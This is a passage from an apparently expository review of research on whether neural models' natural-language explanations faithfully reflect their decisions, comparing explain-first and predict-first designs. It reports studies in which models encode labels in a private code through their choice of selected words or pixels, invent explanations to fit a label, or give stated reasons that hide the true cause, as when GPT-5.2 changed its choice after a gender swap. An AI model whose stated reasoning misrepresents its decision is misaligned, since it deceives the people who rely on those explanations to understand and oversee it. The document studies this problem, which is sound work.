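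Networks can learn such codes by themselves. In *Have We Learned to Explain?*, Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues (2021) applied an existing method, which trains a selector and a classifier together, to images of handwritten digits. The selector could pass on only one pixel of each image, but the classifier still identified 96.0% of the digits. The pixel's position can identify the digit if the selector uses a different position for each digit. They also proved that training can favour this. The best solution selects at most one feature if the input fully determines the label, there are at least as many features as classes, and the training objective penalizes each extra feature.

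Jacovi and Goldberg looked for similar codes in systems that process text. They trained a classifier to predict each system's decision from the positions of the selected words, without the words themselves. On film reviews, where guessing would be right 50% of the time, the classifier was right 69.11% of the time for a system whose two parts were trained together and 54.23% of the time for one whose parts were trained separately. They note that this shows the positions contained information about the label, but not that the system used it.

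*Investigating Unfaithful Behavior in Neural Rationale Models* (Holvoet, 2025) reports stronger evidence. The task was to decide whether a document supports or refutes a claim, which is nearly impossible without seeing the claim. A classifier that read only the documents got 56% right on the test set. Holvoet trained selecting systems with a penalty for passing on any part of the claim. The best ones passed on none of the claim and still got about 80% of the test labels right.

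Holvoet then gave the same selected words to an independent classifier trained on full texts. It got 49% of the validation set right, compared with 82% for the classifier trained with the selector. Apparently the selector was determining the label and encoding it in its choice of words, in a way that only the classifier trained with it could decode. Some systems trained without the penalty also selected only 2% to 4% of the claim, and scored 75% to 77% on the test set.

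The two parts of the e-SNLI explain-first system were trained separately, so they could not have developed a private code. But both learned from the same human explanations, including the templates that go with each label. That could be why the classifier returned "neutral" for the garbled explanation about three firefighters. An explanation can lead the classifier to the right label without being true. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) makes a similar argument about a newer method, which describes a network's internal state in words and scores the description by how well the state can be reconstructed from it. A false description can score as well as a true one if it identifies the same state.

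### Contradictory explanations from one model

Camburu, Shillingford and colleagues (2019), in *Make Up Your Mind! Adversarial Generation of Inconsistent Natural Language Explanations*, tested the explain-first e-SNLI model with attention in another way. They tried to make it contradict itself about a single premise. Their search has three steps:

1. Take one of the model's explanations and write statements that contradict it, either by deleting "not" or by switching to another label's template. "One cannot eat and sleep simultaneously" becomes "Eat implies sleep".
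2. Give the premise and a contradictory statement to a second network, which has learned to work backwards from an explanation to a hypothesis.
3. Run the original model on the premise and this new hypothesis, and check whether it produces one of the contradictory statements word for word.

In one case, the premise describes a man snowboarding in midair. For the hypothesis "A guy is outside in the snow", the model predicted "entailment" and generated the explanation "Snowboarding is done outside." For "The guy is outside", it predicted "contradiction" and generated "Snowboarding is not done outside."

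Starting from the 9,824 test pairs, the search found 540 distinct pairs of contradictory explanations. The team checked 100 by hand and judged 82% of the new hypotheses to be realistic, which suggests about 443 genuine cases, or 4.51% of the test set. This is the success rate of one simple search and doesn't indicate how often users would come across a contradiction. The team also tried three times to find contradictions by hand and found none.

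As Camburu and colleagues point out, a contradiction doesn't prove that either explanation is unfaithful. The model may have decided badly in one of the two cases and still produced an accurate explanation of that decision. In this model the classifier's only input is the explanation, so its "contradiction" label did come from the sentence "Snowboarding is not done outside." The error came from whatever made the generator produce that sentence. The man is outside in both hypotheses, and neither explanation indicates why removing "in the snow" should reverse a claim about snowboarding.

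### What led to the explanation

Zheng and colleagues found a milder instability in two systems that select words. They replaced one word in a sentence from a film review with a near-synonym, such as "story" with "narrative", and kept the cases where the label stayed the same. The selection still changed in about a third of cases for the more accurate system and over a fifth for the other. In the more accurate system, over 70% of the changes involved words other than the one replaced.

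They then had graduate students with machine learning experience study ten examples and match selections to the original and altered sentences. The students got 45 out of 80 right, about what guessing would produce. Zheng and colleagues argue that selected words don't count as an explanation unless people understand how the system selects them. They still prefer selecting the words before predicting, and disagree with Jacovi and Goldberg about this.

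In *Faithfulness Tests for Natural Language Explanations*, Atanasova, Camburu and colleagues (2023) tested whether written explanations mention what changed a label. They compared four T5 designs, including an explain-first system whose classifier receives both the input and the explanation. For each test item, they tried to change the label by inserting words. When the label changed, they checked whether the new explanation contained the inserted words. In one example, changing "a suit" to "a blue suit" changed the label from "neutral" to "contradiction", but the new explanation was "A man is not a tall person."

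On e-SNLI, Atanasova and colleagues changed the explain-first system's label for 61% of the items by inserting words into the input. In 58% of those cases, the explanation didn't mention the insertion. Some of these explanations may still have been faithful, because an inserted word can also make a model rely on different words elsewhere in the input. Atanasova and colleagues acknowledge this but expect it to be rare.

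Another test checked whether a model's stated reason is enough to lead the model to the same label. One model labelled a pair "neutral" and wrote, "Just because people are talking does not mean they are having a chat." When this explanation was turned into a new pair, with "People are talking" as the premise and "They are having a chat" as the hypothesis, the model labelled it "entailment".

Among the four designs, the explain-first system had the most failures of this kind on e-SNLI, at 9.7% of all test items, even though the team could build a new pair for only 40% of those items. On ComVE, a task in which the model picks the sentence that contradicts common sense, it had the fewest, at 22.7%. No design was consistently best across the datasets and tests.

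### An experiment that would settle it

A researcher can test whether a system's label depends on the meaning of its explanation by keeping the input fixed and replacing the explanation just before it reaches the classifier. Blank or random text shows only whether the classifier needs something that looks like an explanation, and NILE's shuffling test had much the same limitation. The experiment needs both a paraphrase that preserves the argument and an edit that changes the argument while altering the wording as little as possible. A classifier that uses the meaning should keep its label after the paraphrase and change it after the edit, while one that relies on templates would tend to do the reverse.

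Contradicting a familiar fact in the explanation is a poor test of whether the label depends on it if the classifier also sees the input. A classifier that still answers "entailment" after reading that a dog is a piece of furniture may have ignored the explanation, or it may have used what it learned about dogs in training to reject it.

Invented words avoid this ambiguity. Suppose the premise is "A blick is lying on the porch" and the hypothesis is "An animal is lying on the porch." The explanation "A blick is a kind of dog" supports entailment, while "A blick is a kind of rug" doesn't, although only one word is different. "Blicks are dogs" makes the same argument as the first explanation without using its template. If, over many such items, the classifier predicts entailment with both explanations about dogs but not with the one about rugs, it is using what the explanation means. A classifier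 given only the explanation would need self-contained versions, such as "A blick is a kind of rug, so it is not an animal."

*RFEval* (2026) applies a related intervention to recent reasoning models. It inserts counterfactual reasoning and checks whether the model's later reasoning or answer changes.

Researchers have to edit the input to find out why the generator wrote an explanation, because editing the explanation can't reveal this. In Jacovi and Goldberg's imagined film review, changing "Iran" to "Hawaii" makes the label positive, even though the highlighted word, "disappointed", is still there.

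## Which order tells a reader more about the model?

People who use a model can rarely edit its explanation to see whether the label changes. They read the explanation and form an expectation of how the model behaves. Simulatability measures how accurate such expectations are. An observer, called the simulator, receives a model's input and explanation and tries to predict the label the model gave, even when that label is wrong.

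The simulator's accuracy is a poor score by itself because the simulator can predict the label on easy inputs without any explanation. An explanation can also reveal the label. For example, one CommonsenseQA question is about what marathon runners who have pushed themselves too hard might be prone to, and one option is "exhaustion". A generated explanation reads "if you are running too hard, you are likely to be exhausted." A simulator could pick "exhaustion" from this sentence without the question. The explanation "the answer is exhaustion" would make the simulator even more accurate, but a user who already has the label would learn nothing from it.

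Good explanations usually leak the label too. Hase and colleagues estimate that human explanations leak it for about 85% of CoS-E items and 97% of e-SNLI items. They therefore try to stop leakage from dominating the score without treating it as a fault.

### A score that adjusts for leakage

Their simulator is a T5 network trained to predict another model's labels. During training, they sometimes hid the input or the explanation so that it could later predict from either one alone or from both. If the simulator predicts the label correctly from the explanation alone, the item counts as leaking.

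Each item also gets a gain. This is 1 if the simulator is right only when it has the explanation, −1 if it is right only without it, and 0 if the explanation makes no difference. The leakage-adjusted simulatability score (LAS) averages the gain within each group, then averages the two results:

LAS = ½ × (average gain on leaking items + average gain on non-leaking items)

Suppose a model has explained ten items:

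| Group | Items | Right from the input alone | Right from input and explanation | Average gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leaking | 8 | 6 | 8 | (8 − 6) / 8 = 0.25 |
| Non-leaking | 2 | 1 | 0 | (0 − 1) / 2 = −0.5 |

Overall, the simulator improves from seven right to eight with the explanations, a gain of 10 percentage points. But LAS is ½ × (0.25 − 0.5) = −0.125, or −12.5 points. The explanations raised the simulator's accuracy when they revealed the label and lowered it when they didn't.

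The two non-leaking items together count as much as the eight leaking ones. If the simulator had kept its one correct answer on the non-leaking items, LAS would have been +12.5 instead of −12.5. The score is therefore noisy for any system whose explanations nearly always leak.

The adjustment also doesn't remove leakage completely. Giving the groups equal weight limits how much leaking explanations can add to the score, but within the leaking group, "the answer is exhaustion" would still raise the simulator's accuracy at least as much as a real argument would.

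### Four designs

Hase and colleagues compared four T5 systems that differ in two ways. The explainer either receives a label or works from the input alone. Its explanation either goes to the classifier or serves only as extra training for the network that predicts the label.

When the explainer receives no label and the classifier receives the explanation, the system is explain-first, like CAGE. If the explainer instead writes an explanation for each possible label, the system resembles NILE. The other two systems are joint models. The first predicts a label and then explains it, so it is predict-first. The second produces its label and explanation in separate runs, and neither depends on the other.

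The table gives LAS in percentage points, with 95% confidence intervals. The CommonsenseQA scores are for the three-option development set. For SNLI, the team trained the systems on a tenth of the data and reports that training on all of it confirmed the results.

| Source of explanations | Explainer receives a label | Classifier receives the explanation | CommonsenseQA | SNLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
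| People | yes | n/a | 14.73 ± 3.84 | 4.31 ± 1.97 |
| Explain-first, like CAGE | no | yes | 3.76 ± 1.83 | 0.55 ± 0.87 |
| Label-specific, like NILE | yes | yes | 10.32 ± 3.39 | 6.74 ± 4.53 |
| Joint, separate runs | no | no | −7.07 ± 3.59 | −15.83 ± 1.81 |
| Joint, predict-first | yes | no | −1.31 ± 4.04 | 4.34 ± 4.12 |

Hase and colleagues conclude that explainers do better when they receive a label. This holds for both pairs of systems on both datasets. The confidence intervals overlap in only one of the four comparisons, the one between the two joint models on CommonsenseQA.

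Of the two systems without a label, the joint model with separate runs produced non-leaking explanations that tended to mislead the simulator. This is unsurprising, because one run could explain one answer while the other predicted a different one. The CAGE-like system's explanations tended to leak the label on items where the simulator could already guess it, so they could add little.

But an explainer can be given a label before the model has made its prediction. The label-specific system, which has the highest scores of the four, works this way and chooses its label after writing its explanations. The only direct comparison of the two orders is between the CAGE-like system, which explains first, and the predict-first joint model. The CAGE-like system scored higher on CommonsenseQA (3.76 against −1.31), and the joint model scored higher on SNLI (4.34 against 0.55). The confidence intervals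 overlap on both datasets, so this experiment doesn't show that either order is better.

Without the adjustment for leakage, predict-first would have looked far stronger. On CommonsenseQA, the simulator predicted 92.31% of the joint model's labels from the input and explanation, compared with 82.21% for the CAGE-like system and 90.11% for people. But 85.58% of the joint model's explanations leaked the label. On SNLI, the simulator was right 99.97% of the time, and the interval around the joint model's LAS was wide, probably because so few of its explanations didn't leak the label.

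Hase and colleagues also tried to reduce leakage through training. They rewarded the joint models for explanations that helped a simulator predict the label when it had the input, and penalized explanations that let it predict the label without the input. This reduced the predict-first model's leakage on CommonsenseQA from 85.58% to 75.21%. Its LAS rose from −1.31 to 3.08, but the change was not statistically significant.

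### How well T5 stands in for a person

A T5 simulator may not get the same information from an explanation as a person would. To check, three of the researchers did the simulator's task themselves on 600 items. Their results on which explanations leaked had a rank correlation of 0.53 with T5's, where 1 would be perfect agreement. For the gain on each item, the correlation was only 0.29.

The explanation helped T5 on 159 of these items, but it helped the researchers on only 50 of them. On another 104 of the 159, it made no difference to the researchers, often because they could predict the label from the input alone. They also found leakage in 87 of the 214 explanations that T5 had classed as non-leaking, and the non-leaking group determines half of the score. So LAS shows fairly directly whether an explanation helps another network, but it indicates less reliably whether it helps a person.

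Asking people to rate explanations doesn't solve the problem. Hase and colleagues collected 902 ratings from Mechanical Turk workers on a five-point scale, and the ratings did not follow LAS. Among non-leaking CommonsenseQA explanations, those that helped the simulator averaged 2.28 and those that misled it averaged 2.31. On both datasets, the best predictor of a high rating was whether the simulator could recover the label from the explanation alone. Crowd ratings may therefore be higher for predict-first systems such as WT5 partly because these systems condition each explanation on the label they have predicted.

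### Predicting answers to other questions

An explanation can't give away the answer so easily if the simulator has to predict the model's answer to a different question. Chen, Zhong and colleagues (2023), in *Do Models Explain Themselves?*, call this counterfactual simulatability. If a model answers "yes" to "Can eagles fly?" because "all birds can fly", a reader should expect it to answer "yes" for penguins too. If it does, the model is wrong about penguins, but the reader has correctly predicted its answer from the explanation.

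They measure precision and generality. Precision is the share of follow-up questions that the model answers as its explanation implies, counting only questions for which the explanation implies an answer. Generality is one minus the average similarity between those questions, so an explanation scores higher if it applies to more varied questions.

In one case, GPT-4 answered that it is hard to get a bacon, lettuce and tomato sandwich in Casablanca, because people in Muslim-majority Morocco don't commonly eat pork. From this explanation, a reader would expect GPT-4 to give the same answer about pork belly, but it answered that pork belly is not hard to find there. The explanation was coherent and factually correct, but it led to a wrong prediction of GPT-4's second answer.

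Chen and colleagues compared chain of thought with post-hoc explanations, which the model writes after its answer. They used StrategyQA, a set of yes-or-no questions that require several facts, and a task of choosing which of two replies to an online post people preferred. Language models wrote the follow-up questions. People predicted the model's answers to these questions for StrategyQA, and GPT-4 did so for the preference task.

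| Task and model | Precision, chain of thought | Precision, post-hoc |
|---|---|---|
| StrategyQA, GPT-3.5 | 77.3% | 76.8% |
| StrategyQA, GPT-4 | 81.1% | 83.9% |
| Preferences, GPT-3.5 | 86.3% | 85.2% |
| Preferences, GPT-4 | 93.0% | 91.5% |

Chen and colleagues expected chain of thought to be more precise than explanations given after the answer, because the model produces it first, but they found no clear difference. The comparison is slightly inexact because they generated new follow-up questions for each explanation, so the two kinds were tested on different questions. They also did not measure how well people could predict the answers without an explanation, and guessing would be right about half the time.

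Across explanations of the same StrategyQA question, precision had a correlation of only about 0.02 with plausibility, which people rated by factual correctness and coherence. The raters' scores correlated with each other at about 0.38, so noise in the ratings can't fully explain the low correlation. Training a model to write explanations that people like might therefore do little to help people predict what the model will do.

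### Two later comparisons of the orders

In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, Hong and Roth (2026) added the missing baseline by having two language models, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4.1, predict answers with and without explanations, again on StrategyQA. The order again made almost no difference. Chain of thought raised GPT-3.5's accuracy by an average of 30.2 points and post-hoc explanations by 31.5. For GPT-4.1, the stronger judge, the gains were 14.9 and 15.6 points.

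These gains are misleadingly large because the judges could decline to guess, and declining counted as an error. With one set of follow-up questions, GPT-4's chain of thought raised GPT-3.5's accuracy from 47.6% to 80.7%. But GPT-3.5 also guessed more often, on 91.4% of the questions instead of 56.6%. When it guessed, its accuracy rose only from 84.3% to 88.2%.

The 28 people who did the same task had to guess every time. GPT-4's explanations raised their accuracy from 61.4% to 63.4%, which could easily be chance with 700 predictions in each condition. Their average confidence rose much more, from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale.

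A second experiment, in *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (Hong and Roth, 2026), gave a very different result. Three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters answered questions about Wikipedia passages, including some questions that the passages didn't answer. GPT-5 mini then predicted how each model would answer another question about the same passage. Chain of thought increased GPT-5 mini's exact matches by 18 to 24 points, while post-hoc explanations increased them by only 3 to 4.

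This result supports explaining first less strongly than it appears to, because the prompt for GPT-5 mini did not include the passage, so an explanation could help just by revealing what the passage contained. In one example, the follow-up question was when the Office of Eastern Medicine was founded. GPT-5 mini could learn from the chain of thought that the passage mentions only an Office of Western Medicine, and it correctly predicted that the model would give no answer. The prompts also differed in more than order, since the chain-of-thought prompt asked the models to cite evidence from the passage step by step.

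Hong and Roth tested how much of this help was specific to the model by using one model's chain of thought to predict another's answers. Llama's chain of thought raised exact matches by 24.0 points for Llama and by an average of 18.2 points for the other two models. About three-quarters of the benefit therefore came from information that helped predict the answers of any of the three models.

### Newer models and a more positive result

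*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (Mayne, Kang and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 language models, including versions of GPT-5, Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3. Most of the questions came from tables of data about people. For example, a model might be given an employee's age, salary and years of service and have to predict whether the employee will leave soon. The follow-up question described another case from the same table that differed in at most two features. Using real cases avoids impossible combinations, such as a patient in her thirties who went through menopause after 40.

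Five other language models predicted each answer, once without the explanation and once with it. Mayne and colleagues divided the improvement by the largest improvement possible:

Normalized gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

GPT-5.2's explanations raised the predictors' accuracy from 72.50% to 82.05%. The normalized gain, or the share of errors removed, was about 35% (9.55 / 27.50). Every model's explanations helped on average, with normalized gains from 11% to 37%.

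Mayne and colleagues randomly varied whether the prompt asked for the answer or the explanation first, and their main results pool the two orders. Their finding that self-explanations help therefore does not favor either order. Most of the models also reason before they reply, so a model that gives its answer first may have reached that answer while reasoning, which means its reply is not a clean example of predicting first. Explanations from Gemma 3, the only model family without this reasoning, also helped.

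One side experiment comes closer to comparing the orders. For the Qwen 3 models, Mayne and colleagues compared the raw chain of thought with the explanation in the reply, which the model writes after that reasoning. The explanation consistently gave the larger gain. But it was also much shorter, averaging 135 words against 722, and the prompt had asked for the factors that influenced the decision. A clear summary may be easier to use than a long chain of thought, whichever comes first.

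Part of the overall gain came from explanations making the predictors less likely to wrongly predict that a small change in the case would change the answer. When the answer stayed the same, Qwen3-32B made this mistake in 38.8% of cases without an explanation and 20.4% with one. Its overall accuracy rose by 11.9 points, while that of the best predictor, Gemini 3 Flash, rose by only 4.8, from 79.4% to 84.2%.

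The benefit may also depend on the kind of question. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) tested post-hoc explanations of unusual behaviour and mistakes on open-ended prompts. Explanations from two Qwen models did not improve accuracy across five simulators, which already had the transcript of what the model had done. After the researchers trained the Qwen models to explain themselves, the explanations helped weak simulators but made strong ones less accurate, because the explanations contained confident, specific predictions that were often wrong.

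### Useful for prediction, but faithful?

An explanation can improve a simulator's predictions of a model without describing how the model decided. For example, the explanation that a patient's chest pain suggests heart disease may remind the simulator of a medical fact that most models use, which would help even if this model had decided on other grounds. The simulator can also succeed by working out the correct answer and assuming that the model will too. *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (2026) uses a simulator prompt that warns against this, because the model being predicted makes mistakes.

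Mayne and colleagues tested whether another model's explanations would help as much by replacing each explanation with one from a different family of models that had given the same answer. For the GPT-5 family, the normalized gain was 35.9% with a model's own explanations and 31.7% with the substitutes, or about nine-tenths as much. Across all five families, a model's own explanations were better by 1.7 to 4.3 points. This small difference is better evidence than the full gain that models can report something about themselves.

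One example shows what that remainder might contain. GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 both predicted that an employee would leave soon. GPT-5.2's explanation stressed her short time at the company, while Claude's stressed her low pay and junior position given her age and education. In the follow-up case, the employee had more years of service and a higher degree. GPT-5.2 changed its answer and Claude did not, as their own explanations had suggested. All five predictors got each model's answer right when they had that model's explanation and wrong when they had the other model's.

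Other explanations were badly misleading. In one dilemma, GPT-5.2 chose to let a car with failed brakes continue ahead and kill four people in the car, instead of swerving and killing four pedestrians. It explained that staying on course is generally better than swerving into people. The people in the car were men and the pedestrians were women. When the researchers swapped the genders, GPT-5.2 chose to swerve. Depending on the model, all five predictors were wrong for about 5% to 15% of explanations, although this may include cases they would have got wrong without the explanation.

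A failed prediction doesn't prove that an explanation is unfaithful either. Chen and colleagues imagine a model that explains an answer by stating that omnivores can use chopsticks, then answers that pigs can't. If the model has wrongly learned that pigs aren't omnivores, it has followed its stated rule, and the reader's prediction fails only because the reader knows that pigs are omnivores.

These tests also can't show whether an explanation caused the answer, because a given sentence gets the same score whether the model wrote it before or after answering.

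## What happens when the input is an image

A generator can copy the relevant words from a sentence into its explanation, but it has to describe what a photograph shows before it can reason from it. A classifier that receives only the explanation loses any detail the generator leaves out. For example, if the hypothesis is that a man is wearing a hat and the explanation mentions only his coat, the classifier can't recover the right label.

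An early experiment with bird photographs gives a rough idea of how much information can be lost when a sentence replaces an image. In *Generating Visual Explanations*, Hendricks, Akata and colleagues (2016) used pictures of 200 species, which an existing image classifier identified with 84% accuracy. They trained a text classifier to name the species from a person's one-sentence description, and it was right 22% of the time. Many of the sentences, such as "This is a white bird with grey wings", fit several species. Their writers were describing birds, not justifying a choice of species, so explanations would probably lose less information.

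### Answering first, then explaining

Most early systems for images avoided this problem by predicting first. In Hendricks and colleagues' system, a classifier picks the species, then a second network generates a sentence from the image and that species. They distinguish introspection, which explains how the network reached its output, from justification, which explains how the visible evidence fits that output. They chose justification because it may be more useful to non-experts, so they weren't aiming for faithfulness.

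Hendricks and colleagues also rewarded the generator when the text classifier could recover the correct species from its sentence. The classifier then identified the species from 59.13% of the sentences, compared with 22.32% for a captioning network that had neither the label nor the reward. They call this measure unfair because the training optimized it directly. The label could also override the picture. When they supplied the wrong label "painted bunting", a brightly coloured species, for a photo of a cliff swallow, the generator described a red belly and a blue head that the bird didn't have.

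*Multimodal Explanations* (Park, Hendricks and colleagues, 2018) extended the approach to questions about photos (the VQA-X dataset) and to naming activities (ACT-X). For ACT-X, annotators saw the correct activity and completed the sentence "I can tell the person is doing (action) because...". The paper's model, PJ-X, answers first, then uses the image, question and answer to generate an explanation and highlight part of the image. Its explanations fit wrong answers too. In one case, it wrongly chose "vacuuming", highlighted an object that looked like a vacuum cleaner and explained the answer accordingly.

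Park and colleagues tested whether people could tell when the model was right. The model was right on half of the items, and people saw the image and the correct answer, but not the model's answer. PJ-X's explanations raised their accuracy from 57.5% to 70.0% on VQA-X and from 51.5% to 80.5% on ACT-X. Much of this gain could come from label leakage. For example, if the explanation mentions a vacuum cleaner but the correct answer is another activity, people can tell that the model was wrong without learning why.

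*e-ViL* (Kayser, Camburu and colleagues, 2021) compared four predict-first systems of this kind. People rated how well each explanation justified a correct answer. The best system, e-UG, averaged 68.5 out of 100, while human explanations averaged 79.3. Raters marked 15.9% of e-UG's explanations and 25.0% of PJ-X's as untrue to the image. Kayser and colleagues also note that many human explanations in VQA-X, such as "because she is riding a wave on a surfboard" for "surfing", could be guessed from the answer alone. They left faithfulness to future work.

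In these systems, one network generates the answer and another the explanation. Sammani, Mukherjee and Deligiannis (2022) argue in *NLX-GPT* that this separation disconnects the explanation from the reasoning behind the answer. Their model generates both in a single string, which *The Illusion of Competence* (2024) gives as "the answer is <answer> because <explanation>". Sammani and colleagues describe the two outputs as simultaneous, but the answer comes first, as in WT5. Sharing a network allows the explanation to draw on whatever produced the answer, but doesn't guarantee that it does.

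Sammani and colleagues use the explain-first design as a test. A small text model receives the question and the explanation, but not the image, and has to predict the answer, such as "giraffe" when the explanation mentions a long neck and black spots. On e-SNLI-VE, a version of e-SNLI with photos, the text model scored 93.10% with human explanations and 73.43% with NLX-GPT's, close to NLX-GPT's own label accuracy of 73.91%. If the test scored answers against the correct labels, the text model could have scored about 73% by copying the labels that NLX-GPT's explanations revealed.

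### A photo in place of the premise

Do and colleagues built e-SNLI-VE to test both orders on images. They started from SNLI-VE, which replaces each SNLI premise with the photo it described and keeps the hypothesis and label. The original label is sometimes wrong for the photo, because a photo shows more than its caption mentions. In one of Kayser and colleagues' examples, the caption describes a man and woman getting married, and the hypothesis puts them inside a church. The pair is neutral given the caption, but other captions of the same photo mention sunlight and an open-air wedding.

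Do and colleagues checked 150 neutral pairs and found that 30.6% of the labels were wrong for the photo. They had crowd workers relabel the neutral pairs in the validation and test sets, and only about 62% stayed neutral. They didn't correct the training set.

The explanations, which Do and colleagues took mostly from e-SNLI, have a similar problem. For a photo of a man cooking, the original e-SNLI explanation is "Cooking in his apartment is cooking", which repeats a detail from the caption. Only 57% of the original explanations in a sample of 100 were relevant to the photo, compared with 83.5% in a sample of newly collected ones. The systems were trained on the original explanations, some of which were about captions that the systems were never given.

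Both systems start with a network that detects regions in the photo and turns each one into a vector. It weights the regions by their relevance to the hypothesis, then combines them with the encoded hypothesis into a single vector *f*. The systems differ in what happens next:

- The predict-first system computes the label from *f*. A decoder then generates the explanation from *f*, with the label as its first word. The training loss has the same form as in Camburu and colleagues' text model, with α set to 0.4.
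- The explain-first system sets α to 0 and generates the explanation from *f* without a label. A separately trained classifier then predicts the label from the explanation alone, without the photo or the hypothesis.

| System | Label accuracy | Relevant explanations |
|---|---|---|
| No explanations | 72.52% | n/a |
| Predict-first | 73% | 20% |
| Explain-first | 69.40% | 35% |
| Explanation-only classifier with human explanations | 90.55% | n/a |

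Each accuracy is an average over the three labels, so the smaller neutral class counts as much as the other two. Do and colleagues hand-graded the relevance of 100 explanations for correctly labelled pairs.

As with text, explaining first gave better explanations and somewhat less accurate labels. The explanation-only classifier lost about 21 points when its input switched from human to generated explanations, compared with about 15 points in the text-only system without attention over words. The larger drop is consistent with visual evidence being harder to put into a sentence, but the mismatched training explanations may account for some of the difference.

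The comparison of orders is slightly better controlled here than in the text experiment, because both systems use the same decoder design. But Do and colleagues again selected the predict-first model for its label accuracy and the explain-first generator for its perplexity. The 15-point gap in relevance is also only just over twice its standard error.

Sometimes the explanation did include evidence from the photo. One photo shows students playing with a soccer ball, which contradicts a hypothesis about a different ball game. The explain-first system generated "Students cannot be playing soccer and baseball at the same time", in which the word "soccer" had to come from the photo, and its classifier predicted "contradiction". In another case, the generated explanation was irrelevant to the photo but followed the pattern "Just because ... doesn't mean ...", and the classifier still correctly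 predicted "neutral". As with the three firefighters, the template alone could have been enough for the classifier to predict the label.

### An explainer that can't see the picture

A predict-first explainer can also write an explanation without using visual evidence, because it can base the text on the answer. Ambsdorf's master's thesis, *Benchmarking Faithfulness* (2022), shows how easily this can go unnoticed. Ambsdorf expects explanations to be more faithful by design when the model explains first, but the experiments don't compare the two orders because they use only e-UG, which predicts first.

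In e-UG, the explainer receives the predicted answer, the question (or hypothesis), and visual and language features from the network that chose the answer. Ambsdorf retrained the system without these features, which left the explainer with no information about the picture. METEOR measures word overlap with human explanations, counting synonyms as matches. The explainer's METEOR score fell only slightly on e-SNLI-VE, from 19.24 to 19.15, and rose on VQA-X, from 20.56 to 21.63.

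In one example, the photo shows someone riding a horse, and the hypothesis is that a person is at a diner ordering an omelette. The full e-UG's explanation was that nobody can ride a horse and order an omelette at once. Without the features, it was that nobody can be "at a diner and at a restaurant" simultaneously. Both versions correctly predicted "contradiction", but the conflict in the second explanation is made up to fit the label.

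Ambsdorf also proposes a faithfulness score. It estimates how much each part of the input contributed to the answer and to the explanation, then compares the two patterns. A score of 1 means they match, and 0.5 means they are unrelated. For the words of the hypothesis in e-SNLI-VE, the scores were as expected: 0.45 for the explainer without the features, 0.52 for the full e-UG, and 0.65 for an explainer that received only the features. On VQA-X, however, the explainer without the features scored higher (0.60) than the one that received only the features (0.49). Two other measures that Ambsdorf proposed didn't correlate with this score. The score is therefore not yet reliable enough to compare designs, and it would be hard to use it to settle which order is more faithful.

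### Both orders in the same model

Newer models that take images and text as input can use either order without retraining. Liang, Rippe and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Explanation-Driven Vision-Language Reasoning via Generation Order Interventions*, asked two such models for an answer and a short explanation in a structured format, and changed only which came first. The models were Qwen-2.5-VL-7B and LLaVA-1.5-7B, which dates from 2023. Each has about 7 billion parameters, which is small by current standards.

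Unlike Do and colleagues' explanation-only classifier, these models still have the image when they answer, so they can ignore the explanation.

Liang and colleagues tested the models before and after fine-tuning. The table gives their F1 scores on e-SNLI-VE.

| Model and correct label | Untuned, explain-first | Untuned, predict-first | Tuned, explain-first | Tuned, predict-first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
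| Qwen, entailment | 81.3 | 81.7 | 83.4 | 87.1 |
| Qwen, neutral | 55.1 | 54.1 | 71.0 | 73.5 |
| Qwen, contradiction | 79.2 | 52.1 | 87.4 | 88.4 |
| LLaVA, entailment | 63.3 | 67.2 | 80.5 | 83.4 |
| LLaVA, neutral | 14.2 | 11.4 | 67.6 | 72.6 |
| LLaVA, contradiction | 62.4 | 75.6 | 83.5 | 86.4 |

Before tuning, prompting the models to explain first raised Qwen's score on contradictions by 27 points but lowered LLaVA's by 13, although the two models are about the same size. The test set has 5,720 contradictions, so neither difference is likely to be due to chance.

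After tuning, both models scored 1 to 5 points higher on every label when they predicted before explaining. The training data may have favoured that order. Qwen generated the explanations for the e-SNLI-VE training pairs after receiving the correct labels, and Liang and colleagues checked that each explanation led to the right label when it came first. The training explanations were therefore more reliable than the ones the models had to work from at test time. Jang and Lukasiewicz found the same problem, known as exposure bias, in text systems. Training on the system's own flawed explanations closed most of the gap there, but Liang and colleagues didn't try it.

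On A-OKVQA, a set of multiple-choice questions that combine a photo with outside knowledge, the differences were much smaller. Liang and colleagues report that Qwen got 80.0% of the 70 hard questions right when it explained first and 75.7% when it predicted first, a difference of three questions. The order changed roughly 12 of Qwen's answers, some for the better and some for the worse, so a net gain of three could easily be chance. After tuning, the gap was one question. On the 1,075 easy questions, predicting first was ahead by 1.6 points before tuning and 1.5 after.

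### Choosing a position instead of a picture

Winoground tests whether a model can match two images with two captions that use the same words in a different order, like "a dog chasing a child" and "a child chasing a dog". Liang and colleagues gave the models one caption and two images, or one image and two captions. The table shows the accuracy of the untuned models, and each row is based on 200 items.

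| Task | Correct option | Qwen, explain-first | Qwen, predict-first | LLaVA, explain-first | LLaVA, predict-first |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choose an image for caption 1 | First | 71.5% | 42.5% | 94.7% | 95.0% |
| Choose an image for caption 2 | Second | 55.5% | 82.5% | 0.8% | 0.8% |
| Choose a caption for image 1 | First | 84.0% | 76.5% | 44.5% | 90.2% |
| Choose a caption for image 2 | Second | 74.0% | 87.0% | 8.5% | 0.7% |

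Averaged over both rows, Qwen scored 63.5% explaining first and 62.5% predicting first, so the order hardly affected how well it matched images to captions. The order mainly changed which position Qwen tended to choose, which is why explaining first seems to help by 29 points in the first row and hurt by 27 in the second. When it predicted first, Qwen was strongly biased towards the second image. LLaVA chose the first image almost every time in either order.

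Formatting also affected the scores. When untuned Qwen explained first, it more often broke the required format, replied that none of the options fit, or wrote its own caption instead of choosing one. LLaVA averaged 26.5% when it explained first and had to choose a caption, below the 50% expected from guessing, so many of its replies may have contained no usable choice. A developer who needs a short, machine-readable answer has a practical reason to ask for it first, but an accuracy gap caused by formatting isn't a difference in reasoning. Formatting can't explain Qwen's gain on contradictions, because Qwen did better there when it explained first, the order with more of these errors. It also doesn't explain much of the predict-first lead on e-SNLI-VE after tuning, because tuning largely eliminated the errors.

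### Should the order leave the answer unchanged?

Liang and colleagues also use the two orders to test faithfulness. Their consistency score is the share of items for which a model gives the same answer in both orders:

Consistency = (number of items with the same answer in both orders) / (total number of items)

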